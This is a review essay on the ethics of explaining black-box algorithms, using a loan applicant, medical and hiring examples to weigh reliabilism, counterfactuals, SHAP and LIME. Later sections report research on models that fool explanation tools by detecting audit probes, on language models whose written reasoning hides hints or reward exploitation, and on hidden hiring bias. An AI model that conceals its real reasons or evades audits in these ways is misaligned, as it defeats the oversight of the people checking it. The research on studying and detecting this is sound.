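Gathering this evidence doesn't require reading the program's weights, but the evidence may not apply at another institution. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

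*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises a later version of the theory, in which Durán groups the evidence into technical robustness, scientific practice and the social processes by which communities come to accept a system. Social acceptance is weak evidence on its own, since judges who consult COMPAS may have accepted it only because the state bought it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace evidence of reliability. Suppose a second program explains how the dosing program works. The doctor then has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque, so the same problem arises again. This is a serious objection to explaining a black box with another program, but it doesn't apply to a printed scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it. Their position on transparency is a little unclear. They say computational reliabilism does not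 require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one of their reviewers' most common concerns was the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

The theory doesn't include a standard for how reliable a system has to be. A dosing program that is right 60 percent of the time is better than a lucky guesser, but no hospital should use it. The required standard depends on what else is available and how much harm a mistake would do.

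Even when an algorithm's result is trustworthy, doctors can disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the results with patients and not follow them blindly. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first is that doctors can believe a result without being justified in acting on it.

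Similarly, the bank may be justified in believing that 74 percent of people who score 0.74 will repay, but somebody still has to decide that 74 percent is too low for a loan.

### Results that people can check separately

Opacity matters less when someone can check the result without relying on the process that produced it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovering a claim and justifying it. A scientist can get an idea from anywhere, including a dream, as long as she later shows by other means that it is true.

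One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. They then measured how sensitive its predictions were to each geometric property and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians based a conjecture on those three and later proved a corrected version. The proof does not use the network, so it would be just as good if nobody understood why the network was right.

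*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites Duede for a stronger claim than he makes, that opacity becomes irrelevant if a model's test record establishes its reliability. Duede thinks that past success usually falls short of the standard of proof in most sciences, and that opacity matters when people base a serious decision on the output itself. His argument would justify the bank in using a network to come up with hypotheses about borrowers, but not in refusing our applicant because she scored 0.74.

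Sometimes a computer can do the checking. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can verify every step. If a neural network produces a proof in Lean, mathematicians have to make sure the formal statement means what it should, but they don't need to know how the network found the proof.

Few evaluations of people have a check like this:

| Evaluation | What could confirm it | What remains unchecked |
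|---|---|---|
| A patient has cancer | A biopsy | Cancers in people the system cleared, unless doctors follow them up |
| An applicant will repay | Her repayments | Everyone the bank refused |
| An offender will be arrested again | Arrest records | People who stay in prison |
| A teacher is bad at her job | Nothing that everyone accepts | Usually the whole evaluation |
| An applicant earns $40,000 | Her payslips | Very little |

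Of the checks on medical and social predictions, a biopsy is the most like a Lean proof, because it tests one patient's diagnosis by a separate method. A loan estimate can't be checked this way, even if the bank approves the loan and sees whether the borrower repays. An estimate of 0.74 is good if about 74 of every 100 people who receive it repay, so one borrower's outcome can't confirm or refute it. Most evaluations of people are like the loan estimate, so the case for their reliability depends on results over many people.

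Statistics can give a fairly precise estimate of a network's error rate from its record on past cases. If a network is wrong about 50 of 1,000 past cases that it did not train on, its long-run error rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Huang and Grote point out that this reasoning works only if the test is large enough and future cases resemble the tested ones. The second condition is harder to guarantee, because a bank can test the network on more old loans but not on next year's.

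### Do people explain themselves any better?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people who demand access to an algorithm's inner workings are applying a double standard, because the inner workings of human decision-makers can't be inspected either. Zerilli and colleagues object, for example, to a UK House of Lords committee's recommendation to delay the use of neural networks in decisions that substantially affect people's lives until the networks could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". They say human officials have never had to explain themselves in that sense.

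They find plenty of opacity in the courts. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it, so her written reasons can hide her actual ones. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A review of research found that publicity about criminal cases affects judges and jurors similarly, despite their efforts to be impartial. Having a group decide may not help much, since people sometimes accept an empty justification. In a 1978 experiment, people in a queue for a photocopier were more willing to let someone in if she said she had to make copies than if she gave no reason.

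Psychologists have more direct evidence that people misstate their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

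In an experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and handed over the one the person had rejected. Participants noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Many then explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

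These were quick choices with nothing at stake, whereas a judge may spend weeks on a case. Still, the studies are good evidence that a sincere explanation can be false, and the research on publicity suggests that professional experience doesn't remove hidden influences. A judge's reasons are useful even if they don't describe how she actually reached her decision, because a higher court can reject them if they misstate the law, and a later defendant can demand the same treatment. Similarly, if a loan officer writes that late wages excuse a missed payment, the next applicant with late wages can cite that reason.

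Zerilli and colleagues accept this use of reasons and want algorithms to provide something similar. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing's behaviour by its physical make-up, by its design, or by the beliefs and desires one can attribute to it. He called the last of these the intentional stance. Mary's friends can understand why she stays at home on Saturday if they know she wants to save for a house, without a description of her neurons. Similarly, a car insurer could tell a customer that her driving experience lowered her predicted risk and her night driving raised it. Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations like these to accounts of a system's internal structure.

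They are therefore much less hostile to transparency than the double-standard charge may suggest. They support a right to an explanation and think the level of scrutiny should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an AI makes the decision. They want regular independent reviews of performance for parole or medical screening, but think certification might be enough for a program that recommends films. They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

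The comparison with humans is a limited argument for black boxes. If judges' explanations are unreliable, courts have a reason to examine judges' decisions more closely, but no obvious reason to ask less of software. But Zerilli and colleagues are right that a critic of the lender's network should also say what our applicant would get from a loan officer. If the officer would refuse her after a glance at her file and cite experience as the reason, she would hardly be better off.

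### Two arguments for a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that people should sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms. Their first argument, from determination, uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down.

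From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This tells investigators almost nothing about how to prevent another crash. They need to know that the design let one faulty sensor cause a disaster. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that this kind of explanation can matter for people too, as when a neurological condition makes someone shout obscenities. But scientists often cannot explain human decisions by the structure of the brain, while engineers can at least try to explain algorithms this way. People also control how they design an algorithm, so they bear more responsibility for its outputs than for other people's choices. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that a higher standard for algorithms should be the default, though strong enough reasons could override it.

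This argument is convincing for investigators and engineers. Someone who cares only about reliability can also accept it, because finding design faults is one way to make a system reliable. It is less convincing for our applicant, because a diagram of the network may not help them. It also doesn't show that a system must be understandable before anyone uses it, since a test with a disconnected sensor might have revealed the fault in the aircraft.

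Their second argument concerns what they call proper black boxes, whose "reasons" people have no way to know. They imagine a neural network that finds dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 pixels. One of the features it computes might be x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the value of a pixel. This feature could be decisive, but it doesn't correspond to any belief a person could express, such as "dogs have four legs". Knowing that changing one pixel's colour would change the output doesn't help much, because that pixel may make no difference in the next picture. Another program could produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether it matched the feature.

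Günther and Kasirzadeh say that for such systems we must require explanations of the design, and therefore apply a double standard. It is doubtful that this is a double standard, because if officials must give reasons that people can understand, a network that cannot give any fails the same standard that applies to humans. The argument is still a problem for Zerilli and colleagues, who expect algorithms to be able to meet that standard.

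Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another possible reason to treat people and machines differently, although they do not develop it. People have a right to privacy, which machines lack, that protects them from intrusive inspection. A bank might wrong a loan officer by recording her brain activity all day, but it would not wrong the network by recording every calculation.

### An average can hide a group

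The evidence on human judges suggests that people should test decisions whether a person or an AI makes them. A single accuracy figure is not a sufficient test. An auditor might find that 95 percent of 10,000 decisions were right, even though only 70 percent were right for the 500 recent immigrants with short credit records.

| | People | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 500 | 150 | 30% |
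| Everyone else | 9,500 | 350 | 3.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The group contains 5 percent of the people but receives 30 percent of the wrong decisions. Its members are about eight times as likely as other people to get one, and a bank that reports only the 95 percent figure would hide this.

The auditor can find the problem without examining how the model works. She needs to know each decision, whether it was right, and whether the person belongs to the group. Even a random sample of 500 decisions would include about 25 on the immigrants. Seven or eight of those would be wrong, compared with about one at the error rate for everyone else.

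However, she has to think of testing this group, and the bank may not record where people were born. If each file contains 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 40 groups defined by one fact and another 760 defined by two. If she tests all 800 and flags any result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, she can expect about 40 false alarms, so she has to test the flagged groups again on new data. A readable model can help her choose which groups to test. Anyone who sees that a scorecard gives points for years at an address will think of checking people who have recently moved.

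Applicants can't establish a model's reliability themselves. Huang and Grote say that experts have to produce the evidence and that the public should receive assurance that it exists. They place the burden of proof on developers and the institutions that use the models. One way to inform the public is a model card, a short document that describes how a model performs and what choices its designers made.

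### What the tests miss

Conditions can change after a test. Suppose the immigrants in the example grow from 500 to 2,000 of every 10,000 applicants while the error rate in each group stays the same. The system will make about 895 mistakes instead of 500, although nobody has altered it. An auditor who knew the separate rates could have predicted this, but not a recession in which reliable borrowers start to miss payments, because the old records contain no such people. Huang and Grote note that models often do very well in training and then fail in use. Some researchers look for warning signs in explanations of the model, while others think it is more efficient to clean the data or to flag inputs unlike those in the training set. The bank can also keep testing, but if borrowers take two years to default, it may not discover the problem until then.

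A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote's examples include a health system that used the cost of people's care as a measure of how much they needed. If some patients receive less treatment for the same illness, their care costs less, and a model that predicts costs perfectly will rank them as healthier than they are. Testing its predictions against actual costs would not reveal this error.

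A similar problem arose with a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Its predictions were accurate under existing practice, but a hospital that used them to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. To notice such mistakes, people need to know what a model predicts and where its data came from. They can often learn this without reading any weights, but not from an accuracy figure alone.

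Good results for a group do not show that the system treated each member properly. Huang and Grote observe that a model can perform similarly for different racial groups and still give an individual grounds to say it discriminated against her. If she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else in her file the same, she still has grounds for complaint even if the model's errors balance out across groups. If race is one of the inputs, anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the race in her file and running the model again.

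More ordinary mistakes are also hard to find in a test record. If the missed payment in our applicant's file belongs to someone else, the network may have processed the file correctly, and its 95 percent accuracy does not show that her case is one of the mistakes. She can correct the file only if she knows about the missed payment. If she disputes how much it counted, she also needs a true account of how the network used it.

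## Do explanations of a black box describe what it did?

Many programs are supposed to explain black boxes, and some only need to be able to run the model. They produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method constructs afterwards. Such an account could show our applicant how much her missed payment counted, but only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what produced her 0.74. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, contrast faithful explanations with plausible approximations, which may not reveal how the system works.

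The dispute over black boxes depends heavily on whether post-hoc explanations accurately describe what the model did. If they do, a bank can keep its network and still give people reasons. If they don't, Rudin has a good argument for readable models, and people who prefer the network have to rely on its test results.

### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose giving people counterfactual explanations. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. They hope such statements will help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The bank doesn't have to disclose its model's weights, because the explanation concerns facts about the applicant.

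On the lender's scorecard, our applicant has 35 points and needs 40. Another $5,000 of income would bring her to exactly 40, and without the missed payment she would have 50. Both counterfactual explanations are true. Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal one describes the "closest possible world", which means that it changes as little as possible. A program can look for it by choosing the altered facts x′ that minimise

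λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's actual facts, f(x′) for the model's output on the altered facts, and y′ for the output she wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and d is a penalty for moving away from the actual facts. λ sets how much the first penalty matters. Suppose the program may change only her income, and every $10,000 counts as one unit of distance. If λ is 1, the best answer is $4,950 more income, which gives her 39.95 points, so she is still refused. The program therefore has to raise λ. When λ is 100, the best answer is within a dollar of the $5,000 she needs.

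Wachter and colleagues compare changes in income with changes in years at an address by dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies among people. If income typically varies by $10,000 and years at an address by four, $5,000 is half a unit and three more years are three quarters of a unit. The program will then report income, the smaller change. If income varied by only $4,000, the same $5,000 would be 1.25 units, and the program would report the address instead. Our applicant would get different advice even though the bank was using the same scorecard. Wachter and colleagues accept that no one measure of distance is right for every case, and they think several varied explanations will often be more helpful than the closest one.

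The search works the same way for the network, and anyone who can run the network can easily check the result by entering the altered facts and seeing whether the estimate reaches 0.80. If it does, the counterfactual is true of the model. It may still be poor advice, because it holds every other fact constant. As Huang and Grote point out, income affects savings, so people often can't change one fact alone. If our applicant has to move to another city to earn the extra $5,000, she loses the 10 points for her current address and ends up with 30 on the scorecard.

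### Dividing an output among the facts

Feature attribution gives each fact about a person a share of the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

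F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The model's output when it has only the features in S is v(S), so the last bracket is the change in output from adding i to that group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The method thus adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes.

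Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from a missed payment and a recent move. The risk is 0.1 with neither fact, 0.2 with the missed payment alone, 0.1 with the move alone and 0.7 with both. Adding the missed payment first raises the risk by 0.1, and adding it second raises the risk by 0.6, so its share of the rise is the average, 0.35. Adding the move first raises the risk by nothing, and adding it second raises the risk by 0.5, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.7.

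Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions for dividing an output in this additive way. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of the other features. This is a good reason to use Shapley values if one is going to divide the output at all, but it doesn't establish what our applicant can conclude from her share.

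In the example, the move gets 0.25 although it changes nothing by itself. That isn't a mistake, because the move greatly raises the risk of someone who has missed a payment. But the applicant might think that correcting the payment would lower her risk by 0.35, when it would actually lower it by 0.6. Suppose a second model gives risks of 0.1, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.7 for the same four cases. The shares are again 0.35 and 0.25, so her SHAP explanation would be identical. But if the bank lends to people whose risk is at most 0.2, correcting the payment gets her a loan under the first model, where her risk falls to 0.1, and not under the second, where it falls to 0.35. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues more generally that SHAP values connect to the prediction only if the model has no strong interactions, such as the one between the payment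 and the move.

A trained network also needs all 60 facts to run, so when SHAP leaves some out, it has to replace them with values from other people, and there is more than one way to do this. Suppose a network uses only income and gives 0.9 to people with high incomes and 0.5 to people with low ones. The two groups are equally large and live in different postcodes. If SHAP fills in incomes typical of the applicant's postcode, a low-income applicant's income and postcode each get −0.1, although the network never uses postcodes. If it fills in incomes from the whole population, income gets −0.2 and postcode gets 0. The second answer describes the network better, but it requires running the network on combinations of facts that no real person has.

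With 60 facts there are more than a billion billion groups, so programs estimate the shares from a sample. LIME, an older method, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most similar copies the most influence. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on artificial data for which they knew the right explanations. Correlations between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did, and exact calculations became infeasible with more than ten features.

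### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't usually compare an explanation of a large network with the right answer, because nobody knows it. But they can change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. The researchers took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods then produced very different maps, as they should have. Two popular ones, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced similar maps after the researchers randomised the higher layers.

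In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. The network memorised more than 95 percent of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Some methods again produced maps that looked sensible. Such a map may only trace the edges of the object in the picture, which is why it convinces people. A map that stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones can't be a good account of what the network learned. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a method is faithful, though, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

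Explanation methods also disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and then compared six methods on four datasets, including criminal records and German credit data. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important or whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. Most of the data scientists had run into this problem at work. They had no principled way to choose between methods, and often used the one they knew best.

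Disagreement doesn't always mean that one of the explanations is false. The missed payment and the move can get very different numbers from the same model:

| Question | Missed payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to the risk by itself? | 0.1 | 0 |
| What is its Shapley value? | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| How much would the risk fall without it? | 0.6 | 0.5 |

All six numbers are correct, but a bank can choose whichever question suits it, and the applicant is unlikely to know there were others.

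A dishonest bank could design a model to fool the tools used to explain it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built a model that classified people by race alone, using the records of defendants whom COMPAS had scored. LIME and SHAP examine a model by feeding it altered files, many of which don't look like real people's. The researchers therefore added a program that detected such files and passed them to a second model, which ignored race. The racist model still classified the real defendants, but LIME then ranked irrelevant features above race in explaining their cases. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick often worked on it too. An auditor can defend against this by testing the model on real files and changing only the race in them.

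Even an honest bank faces a mathematical limit, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorems cover methods, such as SHAP, that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if its shares for the sum of two models equal the sums of its shares for each. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, someone who uses these shares to infer how the model behaves near a particular person may do no better than random guessing.

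For example, suppose a model's estimate depends only on income, and applicants are equally likely to earn $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. Model A gives them estimates of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.96, and Model B gives them 0.96, 0.74 and 0.70. Both average 0.80, so both give an applicant who earns $40,000 a share of −0.06 for income. She might conclude that she should earn more. Under A, a $10,000 raise would get her the loan, but under B it would lower her estimate further. The share is the same because it compares her estimate with the average for all applicants, which doesn't show how her estimate would change if she earned more. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The theorems show that attributions can't be relied on for such questions without further knowledge of the model, not that they are always useless.

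*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further than this evidence supports. It argues that LIME and SHAP explanations cannot support genuine contestability, because someone who challenges one is challenging an approximation of the model. It also objects that tiny changes to an input can produce very different explanations while the prediction stays the same. Both are serious problems for an institution that has to treat people consistently. But some information obtained after a decision is not an approximation. If changing the postcode in our applicant's file and running the network again gives 0.84, the network's output depended on the postcode.

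An attribution can also describe a model correctly but mislead people about the world. Suppose the income on file includes one-off bonuses, which are unrelated to whether people repay. A good model would subtract the bonus to find a person's regular pay, so a faithful attribution has to give the bonus some weight. An applicant might then think the bank penalizes people for bonuses. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that popular methods are unfit for checking the quality of models and data because these methods give importance to features unrelated to what the model is predicting.

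### Explanations that are not the actual reasons

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that these methods are a poor basis for a legal duty to explain, for three reasons. The explanations are not unique, so they don't tell people how to plan. The explanations are also not sincere, because the method looks for an account that fits the output and may miss the reasons behind it. And since a program produces them after the fact, they can't support judgments such as blame. For example, whether we resent someone for refusing to help us depends on why she refused, which we can't learn from an excuse that somebody else composes later.

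Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and would rather have institutions choose openly between an interpretable model and a black box. They accept that the interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate. They worry that a law requiring explanations would let a bank avoid this choice by attaching an explanation program to its black box.

The first complaint seems too strong. Our applicant can plan with two true ways of getting a loan, and she may be glad of the choice. The second is a good objection to any bank that says it refused her "because of" whatever LIME put at the top of its list. It has less force against a counterfactual checked on the model, since that isn't a claim about the network's motives. As for blame, we can blame the bank without resenting the network if the bank knowingly used a model that marked her down for her race. A test that changes only her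 race would be evidence that the model did so, even though someone ran it after the decision.

### What counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations give people enough information to challenge a decision. They distinguish three purposes. Justification concerns whether an institution should use the model at all. Recourse helps someone get a better decision in future. Contestability means giving the person affected information on which to base a demand that the institution revoke a decision it has already made. They set a fairly low standard for this information, which has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review but doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

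Recourse helps people plan, but it assumes that the refusal was correct and that the applicant is the one who should change. If the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else, advice to earn $5,000 more misleads her into trying to fix something that isn't wrong. Recourse and challenging the decision also tend to require different facts. She needs facts she can change, such as her savings, for recourse, but a challenge may depend on facts that she can't change and the bank shouldn't use, such as her race. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

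The first kind of error Huang and Grote discuss is discrimination. Suppose Kenji was turned down for a job, but would have got it if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. Either change alone would have been enough. A program that looks for the smallest change may report only the experience. Huang and Grote think Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change, because race shouldn't have made a difference. An employer who can choose which counterfactuals to disclose has a reason to leave out the one about race, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

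Giving Kenji every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Anyone who checked the two characteristics separately would see no effect from either. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each has only two possible values.

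The second kind of error is applying a pattern that holds for most people to someone it doesn't fit. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be if he ate meat. This is reasonable for most people, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case involves too much iron, so the reasoning behind the prediction doesn't apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction only if he knows about iron, fatigue and his own illness.

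Counterfactuals are least useful for ordinary mistakes in the data. Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because its out-of-date figures show that her debts are too high for her income. She would notice the error if the explanation gave the debt-to-income ratio she needed, since she could work out that she already met it, but not if it told her to save a larger deposit. Huang and Grote suggest showing her the file and asking whether it is correct.

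For the other errors, they propose letting people query the model several times with changes they choose. Our applicant could ask the bank to run the network without the missed payment, then with another postcode, then with both changes. This lets her, rather than the bank, choose the counterfactuals, using what she knows about her own life. The bank has to limit the number of queries, because people could use the answers to copy the model or infer private information. With four queries that returned scores, someone could work out all three point values on the old scorecard, though copying the network would take far more.

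People who can make only a few queries need to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them with a patient who knows everything about his daily life but not which part of it causes his headaches. They therefore want caseworkers who know the model, the field and earlier complaints, much as Vredenburgh does. Needing such caseworkers undermines one of the main attractions of counterfactual explanations, their low cost. Better information about the model may also help some people game it, and those who are already well off will usually be best able to. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

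### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine what evidence should get a decision overturned. They prove that three common kinds of explanation can't provide that evidence by themselves, even when combined with correct human intuitions. At most, these explanations show that the model makes an error somewhere near the contested case.

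Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved our applicant if she had earned $50 more. She reasonably thinks two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval of the slightly richer applicant. Similarly, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her estimate, which seems absurd. This suggests that some estimates for applications like hers are inaccurate, but the correct estimate for her could still be below 0.80.

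The third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that are almost always enough to determine the model's decision, whatever the other facts are. It might find that the network refuses nearly everyone like her who has moved within the past year. If she knows that ten years without a missed payment is a sufficient reason to approve someone, and enough of those people have that record, then the network must be wrong about some of them, but she still can't tell whether it is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues think this is only a weak reason to reverse a decision, since most models make some errors.

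They recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is that equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose the bank trains 100 networks that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and 70 refuse our applicant while 30 approve her. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong about her, depending on whether refusing her is right given her facts, so a network picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. This is a strong reason to look at her case again, but it seems a weaker reason to approve her, since the bank can reply that most of the networks agree with its refusal.

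The second kind of evidence shows that a record is false. If our applicant can prove that the missed payment isn't hers, and the network gives her 0.84 without it, the bank can still refuse her only if it doubts its own network. She needs to see her file and run the network on the corrected facts, which is close to what Huang and Grote propose. The third kind is a relevant fact that the network didn't have, such as the letter about her late wages. Freiesleben and colleagues show that ideal predictions based on more evidence don't lead, on average, to more wrong decisions than predictions based on less. But the bank has no ideal model that includes the letter, so in practice someone has to read it and decide how much it matters.

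Providing this evidence would cost the bank money and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a right to contest decisions may mean little without it, and that an institution that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their conclusion is compatible with Huang and Grote's, because a counterfactual that can't justify reversing a decision may still justify a review. Both accounts imply that even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave the applicant without the evidence she needs if the fault lies in her file or in what it omits.

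### The reasons that language models state

Language models can generate reasons in ordinary prose without a separate explanation program. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and then lists specific reasons for its classification. These reasons are easy to read, but the model may not have used them to produce the classification.

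Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote plausible arguments for their answers, but only one of the 426 that the researchers checked mentioned the pattern.

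Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning still often omits what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

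The researchers also trained models in settings where choosing a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit this more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of cases. tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap* (2026) uses these figures to warn developers who show users a model's explanations.

Artificial hints may exaggerate the problem, since a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one place is south of another, and then the reverse. Some models systematically answered yes to both and invented facts to support each answer. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it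 reasoned at length. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) found that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, models' written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it. Stated reasoning therefore seems more informative about hard calculations than about quick influences, such as the effect of an applicant's name on recruitment software. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

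A language model can also produce counterfactuals about its own decisions. Harry Mayne proposes judging them by whether the altered input changes the model's answer in a new conversation and whether the alteration is as small as possible. He and his colleagues found that models usually met the first criterion only by making changes that were far too large. A counterfactual might be, for instance, that an applicant would have got the loan with twice the income, which is true but not very useful if a much smaller increase would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to make changes too small to alter the answer.

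### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for concepts such as a place or a person's sex. This is a more direct way to find out how a network produced an output, and it allows experiments. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a representation of Texas that led to the answer Austin. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model had used the representation of Texas to produce its original answer.

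They also compared how the model added 36 and 59 with its explanation of how it did so. One path in the model estimated the size of the total, and another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from its method of adding.

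Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied such methods to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models CVs together with realistic details about the employer. The models favoured black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. They could infer race and sex from small clues such as a candidate's college. Their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so a rejected candidate could have read all of it without discovering the bias. The researchers then found the internal directions that corresponded to race and sex and neutralised them, which usually reduced the difference to less than 1 point.

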